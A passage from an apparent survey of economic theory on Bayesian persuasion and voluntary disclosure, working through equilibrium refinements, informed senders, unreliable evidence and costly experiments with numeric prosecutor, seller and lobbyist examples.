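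Bayes' rule determines the chief executive's beliefs only after messages that have some chance of occurring in equilibrium. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem uses weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which leaves her other beliefs unrestricted. Suppose she expects a manager to show a pass from one particular test, and he instead shows a perfectly accurate test that found the project sound. Under this standard, she may conclude that the project is unsound and refuse to fund it. If he expects this response, he has no reason to look for proof, and the commitment outcome can still occur in equilibrium. But her conclusion contradicts evidence that she knows he cannot forge.

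Dai and colleagues use a stronger standard, perfect extended Bayesian equilibrium. It requires the receiver to give zero probability to any state that the evidence rules out, even if she did not expect that evidence. She must also take the results at face value if the sender has shown as many as any sender could.

Arieli and Stewart offer a reason for allowing the receiver some freedom. An unexpected experiment may lead her to think that the sender had a larger capacity than she had assumed, and so had more to hide. This is a good reason to discount strong but inconclusive evidence, but not to reject conclusive proof, because no hidden result could change what the proof establishes.

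Titova and Zhang report another argument for the stronger standard. In related games, where an informed sender chooses an experiment, other authors require the receiver to believe whatever a test establishes with certainty, even if she didn't expect the test. Without some such restriction, any outcome in which the receiver is willing to follow the recommendations she gets is an equilibrium, so the theory predicts very little. Dai and colleagues' standard is therefore more convincing for experiments that can settle the question.

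Arieli and Stewart also prove a version of their theorem in which the receiver must assign zero probability to any state that the evidence rules out. The punishing action may then depend on what the sender has shown. For every set of states that evidence could leave open, the receiver must have a response that is optimal for some belief that puts all its probability on that set. In each of those states, the sender must like every action that the commitment outcome assigns to that state at least as much as this response. When this requirement, called the consistent punishment condition, holds, some equilibrium gives the sender the commitment payoff.

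With transparent motives, the condition amounts to requiring that every belief in the commitment outcome be credible. If the evidence leaves only one state open, the receiver must respond as if she were certain of it. This response deters the sender only if proving the state would earn him no more than he already gets there, which is the definition of a credible belief. If the evidence leaves several states open, she can assume the one that is worst for him. The two papers therefore agree about when the commitment outcome survives hidden further experiments.

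The seller passes the test because the buyer has only two actions, adopting or declining. The broker who profits from his client's mistakes and the adviser who wants only small trades also pass, because if either proved which way the price would move, the client would respond in the way that the broker or adviser likes least.

Arieli and Stewart give a further example, in which a consumer investigates his own valuation of a product and chooses what to show a monopolist. Suppose the valuation is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and production costs nothing. Without any information, the monopolist charges 2 and earns 4/3 on average, and the consumer's average surplus is 1/3. With commitment, the consumer could reveal just enough that he always buys and the monopolist still earns only 4/3, doubling the consumer's surplus to 2/3. He can do equally well without commitment, because if he shows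 anything unexpected, the monopolist assumes the highest valuation that the evidence allows and charges that much, leaving the consumer with no surplus.

How much the choice of standard matters depends on how conclusive evidence can be. Arieli and Stewart note that their two versions coincide if no experiment can rule out a state. Many real investigations are like this, since even a large clinical trial leaves some chance of error. The receiver may then dismiss a result that is 99.9 percent conclusive by supposing that the sender has hidden an equally strong result pointing the other way. This belief is possible but strained, and an equilibrium that depends on it is not much more convincing than one in which she rejects outright proof. Under Dai and colleagues' standard, she can't hold this belief if the sender has shown the largest number of results that anyone could have.

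### Many equilibria

Even when every belief is credible, the theorems guarantee only that some equilibrium gives the sender the commitment payoff. Dai and colleagues show that his payoff always lies between the full-disclosure payoff and the commitment payoff, because he can reveal the state in his public experiment. They also find that he may earn only the full-disclosure payoff if his capacity is unlimited.

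Suppose the judge is almost sure that the prosecutor can order exactly one further test, but thinks there is a small chance of any larger number. If she were certain, he could show her one uninformative test, leaving none to hide, and win convictions in 60 percent of cases in every equilibrium. Because she isn't certain, she can suppose, however many results he shows, that he has hidden one more and that it proved the defendant innocent. If she reasons this way whenever he has not proved guilt, his best choice is a fully accurate public test, and she convicts only the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. There is also an equilibrium in which she convicts in 60 percent of cases. The judge does better in the skeptical equilibrium, where every verdict is just, than in the other, where 70 percent are.

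Dai and colleagues found that several existing methods for choosing among equilibria in disclosure games do little to narrow the range. Small costs of running an experiment or disclosing its result don't eliminate either extreme. Much of the difficulty comes from the receiver's uncertainty about which experiments the sender ran. That uncertainty depends on what the sender and receiver expect of each other.

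Announcing a plan in advance might coordinate those expectations. In *Pre-registration and private experimentation*, Schnakenberg, Montgomery and Little study p-hacking, where a researcher can run many tests in private and report only the favorable ones. Their model also has many equilibria, with very different amounts of p-hacking. When the problem is most severe, the researcher does better in equilibria that limit it at least somewhat. They then let the researcher describe the planned experiments beforehand, with no penalty for departing from the plan. If both sides understand the description the same way, this non-binding pre-registration tends to select the equilibrium that is best for the researcher.

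## When the sender knows something before choosing the experiment

The equivalence theorem assumes that the sender initially knows no more than the receiver, but senders often know more. *Informed persuasion* (Paris School of Economics, 2021) gives the example of a drug company that has privately collected data on a drug before it registers a trial. The company must publish the trial's results, but what it already knows can influence which trial it registers.

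When the sender already knows something, his choice of experiment becomes a signal. Koessler and Skreta (2022) observe in *Informed Information Design* that customers may think less of a product if the seller picks a test that is unlikely to find faults. The sender also judges an experiment by his expected payoff given what he knows, rather than by his average payoff over all states. If he knows that the news is good, he can choose a fully revealing experiment, so an equilibrium must give him at least the payoff he would get from that experiment.

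In the models below, the receiver sees both the experiment and its result. In the next two cases, the prosecutor's best equilibrium would be the same if he could hide results, because the judge would treat silence as a failed test.

### A prosecutor who knows the truth

Suppose the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty before he orders a test. *Interim Bayesian Persuasion* (Perez-Richet, 2014) analyzes this kind of game. The sender, who is either a high or a low type, wants approval, and the receiver wants to approve only the high type. If a fully revealing test is available, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those in which the receiver responds optimally and always approves the high type.

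The prosecutor's commitment outcome qualifies because his best test flags every guilty defendant. Suppose he orders that test whatever he knows, so the judge learns nothing from his choice. If he orders any other test, she assumes that the defendant is innocent unless the result proves guilt. Switching tests gains him nothing when the defendant is guilty, because he is already certain of a conviction. When the defendant is innocent, he would lose his 3/7 chance of a conviction by switching, because no test can prove guilt. He therefore wins 60 percent of cases, as he would with commitment.

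An equally well-informed prosecutor who could only disclose what he knew won only 30 percent of his cases. The prosecutor learns nothing from the test, but it picks out some innocent defendants at random, and he can't make it pick out the rest.

The commitment outcome is no longer guaranteed, though. In equilibrium, the sender can also choose a fully accurate test, or any test that flags all the guilty and fewer than 3/7 of the innocent, so the conviction rate can be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent. Perez-Richet notes that small additions to the model can select either end of this range. If the sender cares first about approval and then, as a tiebreaker, about how highly the receiver thinks of him, only full revelation remains an equilibrium.

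### A judge with two sentences to choose from

Koessler and Skreta add a harsher sentence to the prosecutor's example. The judge can acquit or impose twenty or thirty years, and the prosecutor values these outcomes at 0, 2 and 3. The judge acquits if the probability of guilt is below 1/3, imposes twenty years if it is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and imposes thirty if it is at least 2/3. Suppose the prior is 0.2, so 20 of every 100 defendants are guilty.

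A test with posteriors of 0 and $h$ reaches $h$ with probability $0.2/h$. With commitment, the prosecutor has three candidates:

- Aiming for 1/3 earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.
- Aiming for 2/3 earns 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.
- Aiming for certainty earns 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

At 0.2, the concave envelope lies on the line from 0 to 1/3, so the commitment payoff is 1.2. The test that achieves this payoff flags all 20 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, and each of the 60 gets twenty years.

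A prosecutor who knows that the defendant is guilty won't accept this outcome, because he can order a fully accurate test and get thirty years, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. So in any equilibrium, every guilty defendant gets thirty years. The judge would impose twenty years only on a group that included some guilty defendants, and none are left, so each innocent defendant gets either thirty years or an acquittal. At least two thirds of those who get thirty years must be guilty, so the 20 guilty defendants can be joined by at most 10 innocent ones. With at most thirty sentences worth 3 each, the prosecutor's average payoff is at most 0.9. He can earn this in equilibrium by ordering the test that aims for 2/3, for the same reasons as in the two-action case.

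| Outcome | Payoff if guilty | Payoff if innocent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Best equilibrium for an informed prosecutor | 3 | 0.375 | 0.9 |
| Full disclosure | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |

Knowing the truth raises the prosecutor's payoff by 1 in the 20 guilty cases and lowers it by 0.625 in the 80 innocent ones, so he would do better to order the test before opening the file. The judge is better off when he knows the truth, because she then convicts at a belief of 2/3, where she strictly prefers conviction to acquittal. Under commitment she convicts at a belief of 1/3 and gains nothing from doing so.

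These numbers depend on the judge accepting proof even from a test she didn't expect. Perez-Richet requires this here, as Dai and colleagues do for hidden experiments. Koessler and Skreta point out that without this requirement, the prosecutor could also earn 1.2 in equilibrium, or never win.

### The general condition

If the receiver always accepts proof, an informed sender with transparent motives can reach an outcome in equilibrium exactly when it gives him, in every state, at least what proving that state would:

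$$\sum_s \pi(s \mid \omega)\,\hat v(\mu_s) \;\ge\; \hat v(\omega) \quad \text{for every } \omega.$$

The sum is his average payoff in state $\omega$. His best equilibrium payoff is the highest average he can earn from an experiment that satisfies all these inequalities. He reaches the commitment payoff only if some commitment outcome satisfies them. The condition resembles the definition of a credible belief, but it averages over results because this sender must decide whether to prove the state before he sees the experiment's result.

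Some commitment outcome always satisfies the condition when there are two actions, but not always when there are three. In another of Koessler and Skreta's examples, a think tank gets 1 if the government adopts one reform, 2 if it adopts another, and 0 if it does nothing. The government adopts the first reform when its belief in the good state is at most 1/3 and the second when it is at least 2/3. At a prior of 1/3, the think tank's best experiment leads to beliefs of 0 and 2/3 equally often. The think tank then gets 2 in the good state and 1.25 in the bad one. Proving the state would give it 2 and 1, so its private knowledge does not lower its payoff.

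A lobbyist who already knows whether a policy is good can lose almost all of what commitment would add over full disclosure. Suppose a politician's support rises from 0 to 0.99 in a hundred small steps with her belief that the policy is good, and the lobbyist's payoff is the square root of her support. Her prior belief is 0.25. With commitment, he would reveal nothing and get 0.5. But if he knows that the policy is good, he can prove it and get the highest level of support, which requires a belief of at least 0.99. Hardly any bad policies can be pooled with the good ones without lowering her belief below that level. His best equilibrium therefore gives him about 0.251 on average, compared with 0.249 under full disclosure and 0.5 if no experiment were available. Koessler and Skreta show that as the steps become finer, the commitment outcome approaches no disclosure while the informed lobbyist's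 outcome approaches full disclosure.

Koessler and Skreta propose a stricter standard, interim optimality. An outcome fails this standard if, for some other experiment and some belief about who would choose it, every type of sender included in that belief would strictly gain. When the sender's payoff at a mixture of two beliefs never exceeds his payoff at the better of the two, as in the examples above, an outcome meets this standard exactly when it satisfies the inequality. The two can differ when certainty is bad for the sender. Suppose the judge would impose the death penalty if she were nearly certain of guilt, and the prosecutor values that no more than an acquittal. Proving guilt now earns him 0, so the commitment outcome satisfies the inequality and he can earn 1.2. Interim optimality still limits him to 0.9, because both types of prosecutor would gain if the judge responded to an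 unexpected test by raising the probability of guilt to 2/3. Koessler and Skreta acknowledge that the standard is strong. It seems too strong here, since a test that would attract both types gives the judge no reason to raise her estimate.

If the sender's preferences depend on the state, even full disclosure can fail to be an equilibrium. In an example with Koessler and Skreta's payoffs, a broker earns 3 if his client bets on a fall and the price rises, and 1 if she bets on a rise and the price falls. A rise has probability 3/4, and she bets on whichever is likelier. With commitment, the broker would lead her to beliefs of 1/2 and 1 equally often and earn 0.75 on average, all of it when the price rises. A broker who knows the price will fall earns nothing from this experiment, so he gains by switching to an uninformative one if the client would then bet on a rise with any positive probability.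 If she would always bet on a fall, a broker who knows the price will rise gains by switching. The same argument rules out full disclosure. There is an equilibrium in which the broker reveals nothing, and it earns him 0.25 on average.

### Which tests are available

A sender who knows the news is good gets his bargaining power from the fully revealing test. If no available test can prove guilt, the judge can attribute any unexpected choice to a prosecutor with an innocent defendant, and no result will contradict that belief. The commitment payoff of 1.2 is then possible again, but so is a payoff of 0. *On the Equivalence of Information Design by Uninformed and Informed Principals*, by Andriy Zapechelnyuk, generalizes the result that the commitment payoff is possible. If the sender's preferences are monotone and no experiment can establish the state with certainty, informed and uninformed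 senders can reach the same Pareto-undominated outcomes.

A restricted menu that does include a perfect test can be worse for the sender than a free choice. Suppose the judge again has two actions and a prior of 0.3, and every test errs equally often on the guilty and the innocent. An uninformed prosecutor would pick a 30 percent error rate, which flags 21 guilty and 21 innocent defendants in a hundred, for a conviction rate of 42 percent. An informed prosecutor with a guilty defendant insists on the perfect test rather than accept a 30 percent chance of losing, so the conviction rate falls to 30 percent. Perez-Richet finds the same pattern for tests whose results follow a normal distribution.

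He also finds that small changes to the menu of tests can have large effects when the receiver would approve without any evidence. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.7 and the available tests have error rates from 5 to 50 percent. If the error rate is above 30 percent, the judge convicts whatever the test finds, which is ideal for a prosecutor with a guilty defendant. If the court bans tests with error rates above 25 percent, every remaining test could lead to an acquittal, so this prosecutor prefers the most accurate one. Many equilibria exist, but three refinements that Perez-Richet examines all select the one that this prosecutor, the high type, likes best. The ban therefore replaces a test that cannot change the verdict with the most accurate test available.

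### A sender with only a better estimate

A company with early data can usually estimate a product's quality better than the regulator can, but not with certainty. In *Bayesian signaling*, Hedlund (2014) studies a sender whose private estimate of the probability that the state is good is either low or high, and who cannot prove which it is. The sender's payoff rises continuously with the receiver's belief that the state is good, and he can choose any experiment about the state. Under the intuitive criterion, the receiver must attribute an unexpected experiment to a sender with the high estimate if only that sender could gain from it.

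In every equilibrium, the receiver learns either the sender's estimate, because the two types choose different experiments, or the state itself. A sender with the high estimate expects good results more often, so a more precise experiment is less risky for him. If both types chose the same experiment and it did not fully reveal the state, he could switch to a more precise one that would benefit him but not a sender with the low estimate. The published version, *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender* (Hedlund, 2017), reaches the same conclusion with a related refinement called D1.

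For example, suppose a firm's payoff is the square root of customers' belief that its product is good, and the firm privately estimates the chance of a good product at 0.25 or 0.5. If customers knew the estimate, the firm would run no test, because the square root is concave, and would earn 0.5 with the low estimate or 0.71 with the high one. When customers don't know it, a firm with the low estimate could imitate one with the high estimate by also running no test. Under Hedlund's characterization, the firm with the high estimate chooses the best experiment that a firm with the low estimate would not gain by copying. Here, that experiment passes about 85 percent of good products and no bad ones. A pass leads to a belief of 1 and a failure to a belief of 0.13, for an average payoff of 0.63. A firm with the low estimate would earn 0.5 from the same test, the same as it gets by running none.

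The firm with the high estimate gives up 0.07 to distinguish itself, and customers get a test that neither type of firm would have run if customers had known its estimate. Hedlund points out that a drug company with favorable early results would like to show them to the regulator before designing its trial, but the regulator may prefer not to see them, because the company would have less need to run an informative trial after showing them.

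These firms choose different tests, whereas both types of prosecutor ordered the same one. Hedlund attributes the contrast with Perez-Richet's model to that model's single approval threshold and perfectly informed sender. *Signaling through Bayesian persuasion* (Hedlund 2024) extends the analysis to any finite number of states and links separation to cases in which full disclosure would lower the sender's expected payoff under every common prior.

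### Disclosure without an experiment

The informed sender in Titova and Zhang's model runs no experiment, so he can achieve the commitment outcome only if it is also deterministic, meaning that each state leads to a single action. In the example with two sentences, such a prosecutor earns only the full-disclosure payoff of 0.6, for the same reason that he won only 30 percent of the original cases.

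Titova and Zhang show that random evidence removes the extra requirement. Suppose the culprit left blood at the scene, and three in seven innocent defendants share the blood type. The original prosecutor, with a prior of 0.3, knows who is guilty and can prove a match only where there is one. Out of 100 defendants, he proves a match for all thirty who are guilty and thirty who are innocent, and the judge convicts all sixty. The shared blood type plays the same role as the test's random errors. Titova and Zhang prove that a sender with a rich enough supply of such evidence has the same equilibrium outcomes as one who chooses an experiment after learning the state.

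Finer distinctions between states can serve the same purpose. If the state varies continuously and no single value has positive probability, a deterministic commitment outcome always exists, and with two actions the sender can earn the commitment payoff by disclosure alone. With finitely many states and two actions, Titova and Zhang's argument shows that the sender loses at most the prior probability of the one state in which the commitment outcome randomizes. For the prosecutor, that state is innocence, which has probability 0.7, and he loses 0.3. If the judge's decision depended on many possible facts, each improbable, the prosecutor would lose very little.

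## When an experiment may produce no evidence

In the games so far, every experiment the sender ran gave him a result he could show. Real investigations often produce no result. A blood sample may spoil, or a trial may still be running when the regulator has to decide. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) gives the example of a doctoral student who sends a paper to a journal before looking for a job. She will mention an invitation to revise and resubmit, but she may hide a rejection, because employers can't tell her apart from a student whose journal hasn't replied.

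### Why unraveling stops

The standard model of this problem comes from Dye (1985), and Jung and Kwon (1988) analyzed it further. The sender receives verifiable evidence with probability $\rho$, which we call the reliability. Otherwise he receives nothing and cannot prove that he received nothing. The receiver knows the reliability but not whether the evidence arrived.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a product of quality 1, 2 or 3, only half of the sellers have proof of their quality. Of twelve sellers, six have no proof, and their average quality is 2. The other six include two of each quality. If those with proof of quality 2 or 3 show it, the silent sellers are the six without proof and the two with proof of quality 1. Their average quality is (6 × 2 + 2 × 1)/8 = 1.75, so buyers pay a silent seller 1.75. A seller with proof of quality 2 does better by showing it, and one with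 proof of quality 1 does better by hiding it. When buyers knew that every seller had proof, the price of a silent seller's product fell to 1. Here it falls only to 1.75, because most silent sellers have no proof.

The two sellers who hide bad evidence gain 0.75 each, and the six without evidence lose 0.25 each, so the gains and losses cancel. Sellers still receive 2 on average, as they would if everyone proved everything or nobody proved anything. Because the price is linear in buyers' beliefs, persuasion cannot change the average price. Sellers therefore earn the commitment payoff in every possible outcome, including this one.

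The prosecutor can lose convictions if his test may produce no evidence. Suppose he publicly orders his best test and the laboratory loses one sample in four, regardless of guilt. Of a hundred defendants, he can show flags for 45, and the judge still acquits whenever the prosecutor is silent. He therefore gets 45 convictions instead of 60, and no other test gets him more. He falls short because the commitment outcome never acquits a guilty defendant, whereas here some guilty defendants are acquitted because their samples are lost. Arieli and Stewart's bound on the chance of no experiment holds for the same reason.

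### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Gentzkow and Kamenica's theorem that disclosure rules change nothing assumes that the receiver sees the choice of experiment and that the sender can prove any result. A seller who hasn't tested his product usually can't prove that he hasn't, and buyers may not see whether he did. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984; journal version 1985) studies a seller who decides whether to test. In this setting, a duty to disclose can lead him to stop testing.

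To see why, suppose the prior is 0.25 for the firm whose payoff is the square root of customers' belief that its product is good. The firm can run a free, fully accurate test or no test, and customers can't see which it chose.

Suppose first that the firm may hide results. If customers took silence to mean that the firm hadn't tested, their belief would stay at 0.25 and the firm would earn 0.5 by staying silent. It would then do better to test in secret, show a good result and hide a bad one, for an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The firm has the same incentive to test whenever silence leaves customers less than certain that the product is good. So the firm always tests, customers take silence to mean a failed test, and the firm earns the full-disclosure payoff of 0.25.

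Now suppose the law requires firms to report every test and regulators can enforce it. If the firm reports nothing, customers can be sure it hasn't tested. The firm therefore skips the test and earns 0.5, its commitment payoff. Customers learn nothing, whereas they would learn everything if reporting were voluntary. If customers could see whether the firm had tested, it would skip the test under either rule, as the irrelevance theorem predicts.

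Research differs on whether the extra testing is worthwhile. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that mandatory disclosure is better when the amount of information is fixed, but that firms acquire more information when they can keep quiet about bad results. Voluntary disclosure can therefore leave society better off. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, recommends mandatory disclosure for sellers because the freedom to stay silent gives them too much incentive to acquire information. His analysis depends on whether information can raise the value of what is sold or is mere foreknowledge.

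*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a regulator that can catch and fine firms that hold back findings. Stricter enforcement poses the same tradeoff, since it reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from investigating. The best policy may therefore tolerate some hiding.

### Choosing among tests in secret

DeMarzo and colleagues give the seller a much wider choice. He owns an asset that he will sell for its expected value, and he picks one test from an arbitrary set. The tests can differ in what they reveal and in how often they produce no result, but each has some chance of producing none. Buyers learn which test he took only if he shows them its result.

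Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the seller can choose any pass mark $t$ for a test that produces a result three times in four. A pass proves that quality is above $t$, so buyers then pay $(1+t)/2$. Silence has two sources. A quarter of all sellers have no result, with average quality 1/2, and a further $\tfrac34 t$ have failed, with average quality $t/2$. The value of silence is therefore

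$$N(t) = \frac{\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac34 t\cdot\tfrac t2}{\tfrac14+\tfrac34 t} = \frac{1+3t^2}{2(1+3t)}.$$

| Pass mark buyers expect | Value of silence | Price after a pass | Average if he uses that mark | Most he can earn by switching in secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.350 | 0.600 | 0.5 | 0.508 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.750 | 0.5 | 0.508 |
| 0.8 | 0.429 | 0.900 | 0.5 | 0.552 |

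If buyers expect a mark of 0.5, they pay 0.35 for silence. A seller whose quality is between 0.35 and 0.5 would then fail the test and get less than his asset is worth. If the seller secretly lowers the mark to 0.35, assets in that range can pass. He then passes about 49 percent of the time and earns 0.508 on average. If buyers expect a mark of 0.2, some assets that pass are worth less than silence, so he gains by raising the mark to 0.35. He has no reason to switch if the mark equals the value of silence, which happens only at 1/3. This is also the lowest value that silence can have.

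DeMarzo and colleagues' general result, which they call the minimum principle, is that in equilibrium the seller's test and his rule for hiding results make the value of silence as low as any available test and rule could make it. Suppose buyers expected test A, but test B would give silence a lower value. If they saw him switch to B, he would still earn the average value of the asset. Because they don't see the switch, they keep paying the higher price for silence, and he earns more than that average. The principle extends the unraveling result of Grossman and Milgrom, since buyers still take the worst view of silence that is consistent with what they know, which now includes some chance that the test produced nothing.

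If the seller's choice of test were public even when he stayed silent, he would earn 0.5 from every test and could choose any of them in equilibrium. He would not test at all if testing cost anything. When the choice is secret, he tests even at a cost of up to 1/6, the difference between the asset's average value and the value of silence, although testing gains him nothing on average. (Whitmeyer and Zhang find a similar contrast when finer evidence costs more.) His payoff before costs equals the commitment payoff in both cases, but when the choice is secret he pays for tests he would skip if it were public.

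More reliable and more informative tests lower the value of silence, so the seller prefers them. A manager who can hide a poor outcome has a related reason to prefer risky projects. But the minimum principle gives the seller no reason to provide detail about good assets. A test that revealed the exact quality would give silence the same value as the pass/fail test, because he would still hide everything below 1/3. If pass/fail tests are cheaper or produce results more often, sellers will use them.

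These tests are too easy for buyers. With a mark of 1/3, a seller whose quality is 0.35 gets a price of 0.667, although the value of silence is much closer to 0.35. DeMarzo and colleagues measure accuracy by the squared gap between price and quality, and show that the best mark lies midway between the price after a pass and the value of silence, which is about 0.58 in the example. With that mark, prices reflect 46 percent of the variance in quality, up from 33 percent. A regulator can achieve this by making that mark the minimum, since the seller will then choose the lowest mark allowed.

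DeMarzo and colleagues also consider a seller who has some information before he chooses a test. In equilibria where his choice reveals that information, a seller with bad news still follows the minimum principle, while one with good news sets himself apart by taking a harder test.

### Why unreliable tests become pass/fail

With a linear payoff, the sender gains nothing from persuasion, so unreliable evidence cannot reduce that gain. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) studies a sender who can gain from persuasion. The receiver accepts a project if its expected quality is at least as high as her outside option, which only she knows. If her expectation is $x$, the sender's payoff is the probability $G(x)$ that her outside option is no higher than $x$. The distribution of outside options has a single peak above the project's average quality, so $G$ curves upward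 below the peak and downward above it. All tests are equally reliable.

When the test always produces evidence, the unraveling argument applies and the sender discloses everything he finds. He reaches the commitment outcome whether or not the receiver sees which test he chose. Because of the shape of $G$, his best test reveals qualities below a threshold exactly and gives all qualities above it the same passing grade.

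We can compute that mark for a case Shishkin illustrates, in which quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the outside option has a triangular distribution that peaks at 0.6. Then $G(x)$ is $\tfrac53x^2$ up to 0.6 and $1-\tfrac52(1-x)^2$ above it. The commitment test reveals qualities below 0.347 and pools the rest. With this test, the receiver accepts 50.2 percent of the time, compared with 46.7 percent under full disclosure and 41.7 percent without a test.

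When the test sometimes produces nothing, the sender hides any result that is worse for him than silence, so measuring the lowest qualities exactly gains him nothing. With a reliability of 90 percent, he hides everything below 0.24. His test is then equivalent to one that fails qualities below 0.24, reports those between 0.24 and 0.347 exactly, and passes the rest. As reliability falls, the receiver infers a higher quality from silence, and the failing range grows. At a reliability of about 72 percent, the top of that range reaches 0.347 and no qualities are reported exactly. Below that reliability, the sender uses a pass/fail test.

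### Why the pass mark moves in opposite directions

Shishkin proves that, among these pass/fail tests, higher reliability raises the pass mark if the receiver sees the sender's choice and lowers it if she doesn't. We can see why by comparing the sender's gains from passing and failing a borderline project of quality $t$. Let $m$ be the receiver's expectation after a pass and $N$ her expectation after silence.

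Passing the project wins acceptance with probability $G(m)$, but it also lowers the average quality of passing projects. Its net worth is

$$G(m)-(m-t)\,G'(m).$$

If the sender sets the mark in secret, failing the project is worth $G(N)$, because the receiver doesn't know that he has moved the mark and her view of silence stays the same. If he sets it in public, she takes the extra failure into account, and failing the project is worth only

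$$G(N)-(N-t)\,G'(N).$$

The sender sets the mark at the quality where passing and failing are worth the same. With a straight-line payoff $G(x)=x$, passing is worth $t$ and failing in secret is worth $N$, so the mark equals the value of silence, as in the asset example. Failing in public is also worth $t$, so the sender does equally well with any public mark.

The table below shows the marks and acceptance rates in Shishkin's case. In the last column, the sender must report every result he gets, so the receiver takes silence to mean only that no evidence arrived. The sender then uses the commitment test at every level of reliability.

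| Reliability | Public mark | Secret mark | Acceptance, public choice | Acceptance, duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 42.3% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.38 | 43.4% | 45.9% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| 100% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 50.2% | 50.2% |

When reliability rises, the receiver becomes more suspicious of silence. A sender who chooses in secret therefore gains less from failing borderline projects, so he passes more of them and the pass mark falls.

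In public, he must also consider that a borderline failure is worse than the average silent project and so lowers her view of all of them. At low reliability, most silent projects are untested, $N$ is well above $t$, and this effect is large, so he sets a low mark to avoid it. As reliability rises, $N$ falls toward $t$ and the effect shrinks, so he can set a higher mark. Shishkin describes the same choice in terms of frequency, saying that when evidence arrives less often, the public sender makes the test easier so that the evidence that does arrive is more often a pass.

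In this example, choosing in secret lowers the sender's chance of acceptance by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. The freedom to hide results lowers it more. At 50 percent reliability, a duty to report would raise acceptance from 43.4 to 45.9 percent, and the receiver would gain too, because she would see the low results he now hides. The duty matters even though the receiver sees the test, because the sender can't prove that no evidence arrived. Before he knows the result, he wants to reveal bad news about low qualities, and the duty makes him follow through. The duty had the opposite effect on the firm with the square-root payoff, which wanted to reveal nothing and could stop testing once it had to report.

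Even with the duty to disclose, the sender earns less than the original commitment payoff unless the evidence always arrives. If he could also choose the test's reliability publicly, he would pick the highest available, since a more reliable test can reproduce anything disclosed under a less reliable one. Shishkin notes that this argument fails when the choice is secret, so the sender might then prefer a less reliable test.

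## Paying for precision in a single experiment

A sender would always choose the most reliable public test if reliability were free. But larger trials and more precise assays cost more, and the expense can change both what he investigates and what he discloses. The timing of the expense matters because he has already paid for the experiment when he decides what to disclose, but he can still avoid a fee for certifying the result by staying silent.

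### Subtracting the cost from the graph

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in *Costly Persuasion*, extend the concave-envelope method to experiments that cost money. They start with a measure of uncertainty, a function $H$ that gives each belief a number and is concave, so that evidence can never increase uncertainty on average. Entropy is one example. The cost of an experiment is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty on average. If we measure the reduction from the prior, the cost is

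$$c = H(\mu_0) - \sum_s \tau_s H(\mu_s).$$

We can therefore charge each posterior with its own share of the cost and draw the graph of the adjusted payoff

$$v_c(\mu) = \hat v(\mu) - \big[H(\mu_0) - H(\mu)\big].$$

The sender's payoff minus the cost of the experiment is the average of $v_c$ over the posteriors. Its maximum is the value of the concave envelope of $v_c$ at the prior.

Gentzkow and Kamenica measure the reduction in uncertainty from a fixed reference belief, because the cost of a drug trial shouldn't depend on what people thought of the drug beforehand. The method still works, with a more complicated adjustment, but not for every cost function. Suppose the cost of a test were the sum of its accuracy rates in the two states. A coin flip, which is right half the time in each state, would then cost 1 even though it reduces no uncertainty.

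In this model the sender must report every result. He would earn the same if he could hide results, as with free experiments, provided that the receiver sees which experiment he chose and he can prove what it found. The earlier proof still works because he has already paid for the experiment when he decides what to disclose, and because a coarser experiment that revealed only what he discloses would cost no more than the one he ran.

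Costs also give the prosecutor a reason not to collect details that he would hide. Suppose the cost of a test is proportional to the expected squared change in the judge's belief. Then the test that separates strong matches from weak ones costs more than twice as much as the coarser test that wins the same sixty convictions.

### The prosecutor with a bill to pay

Suppose a test costs the prosecutor $k$ times the expected squared distance between the prior and the posterior, in units where a conviction is worth 1. This corresponds to $H(\mu) = k\mu(1-\mu)$, which is proportional to what Gentzkow and Kamenica call residual variance. The prior probability of guilt is again 0.3, and the judge convicts at 0.5 or above.

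The prosecutor never wants a posterior above 0.5, since he would pay more for it and reach it less often. He also never wants two different posteriors below 0.5, because both lead to an acquittal and he could save money by merging them. So if he runs a test, it leads to 0.5 or to some lower posterior $l$. Let $d = 0.5 - l$ be the distance between them. By the averaging rule, he wins a conviction with probability

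$$q = \frac{0.3 - l}{0.5 - l} = 1 - \frac{0.2}{d}.$$

The expected squared movement of a two-result test is the product of the distances from the prior to the two posteriors, here $0.2(d - 0.2)$. His payoff after costs is therefore

$$1 - \frac{0.2}{d} - 0.2k(d-0.2) \;=\; 1 + 0.04k - 0.2\left(\frac1d + kd\right).$$

The last bracket is smallest when $d = 1/\sqrt k$, so the best lower posterior is

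$$l = 0.5 - \frac{1}{\sqrt k}.$$

This formula applies when $k$ is between 4 and 25. Below 4, it would give a negative probability, so the prosecutor sets $l$ to 0 and runs the same test as when tests were free. Above 25, it would put $l$ above the prior, so no test is worth its cost.

| $k$ | Lower posterior | Guilty flagged, of 30 | Innocent flagged, of 70 | Convictions | Cost of test | Payoff after cost |
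|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 20 | 20 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 25 | no test | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

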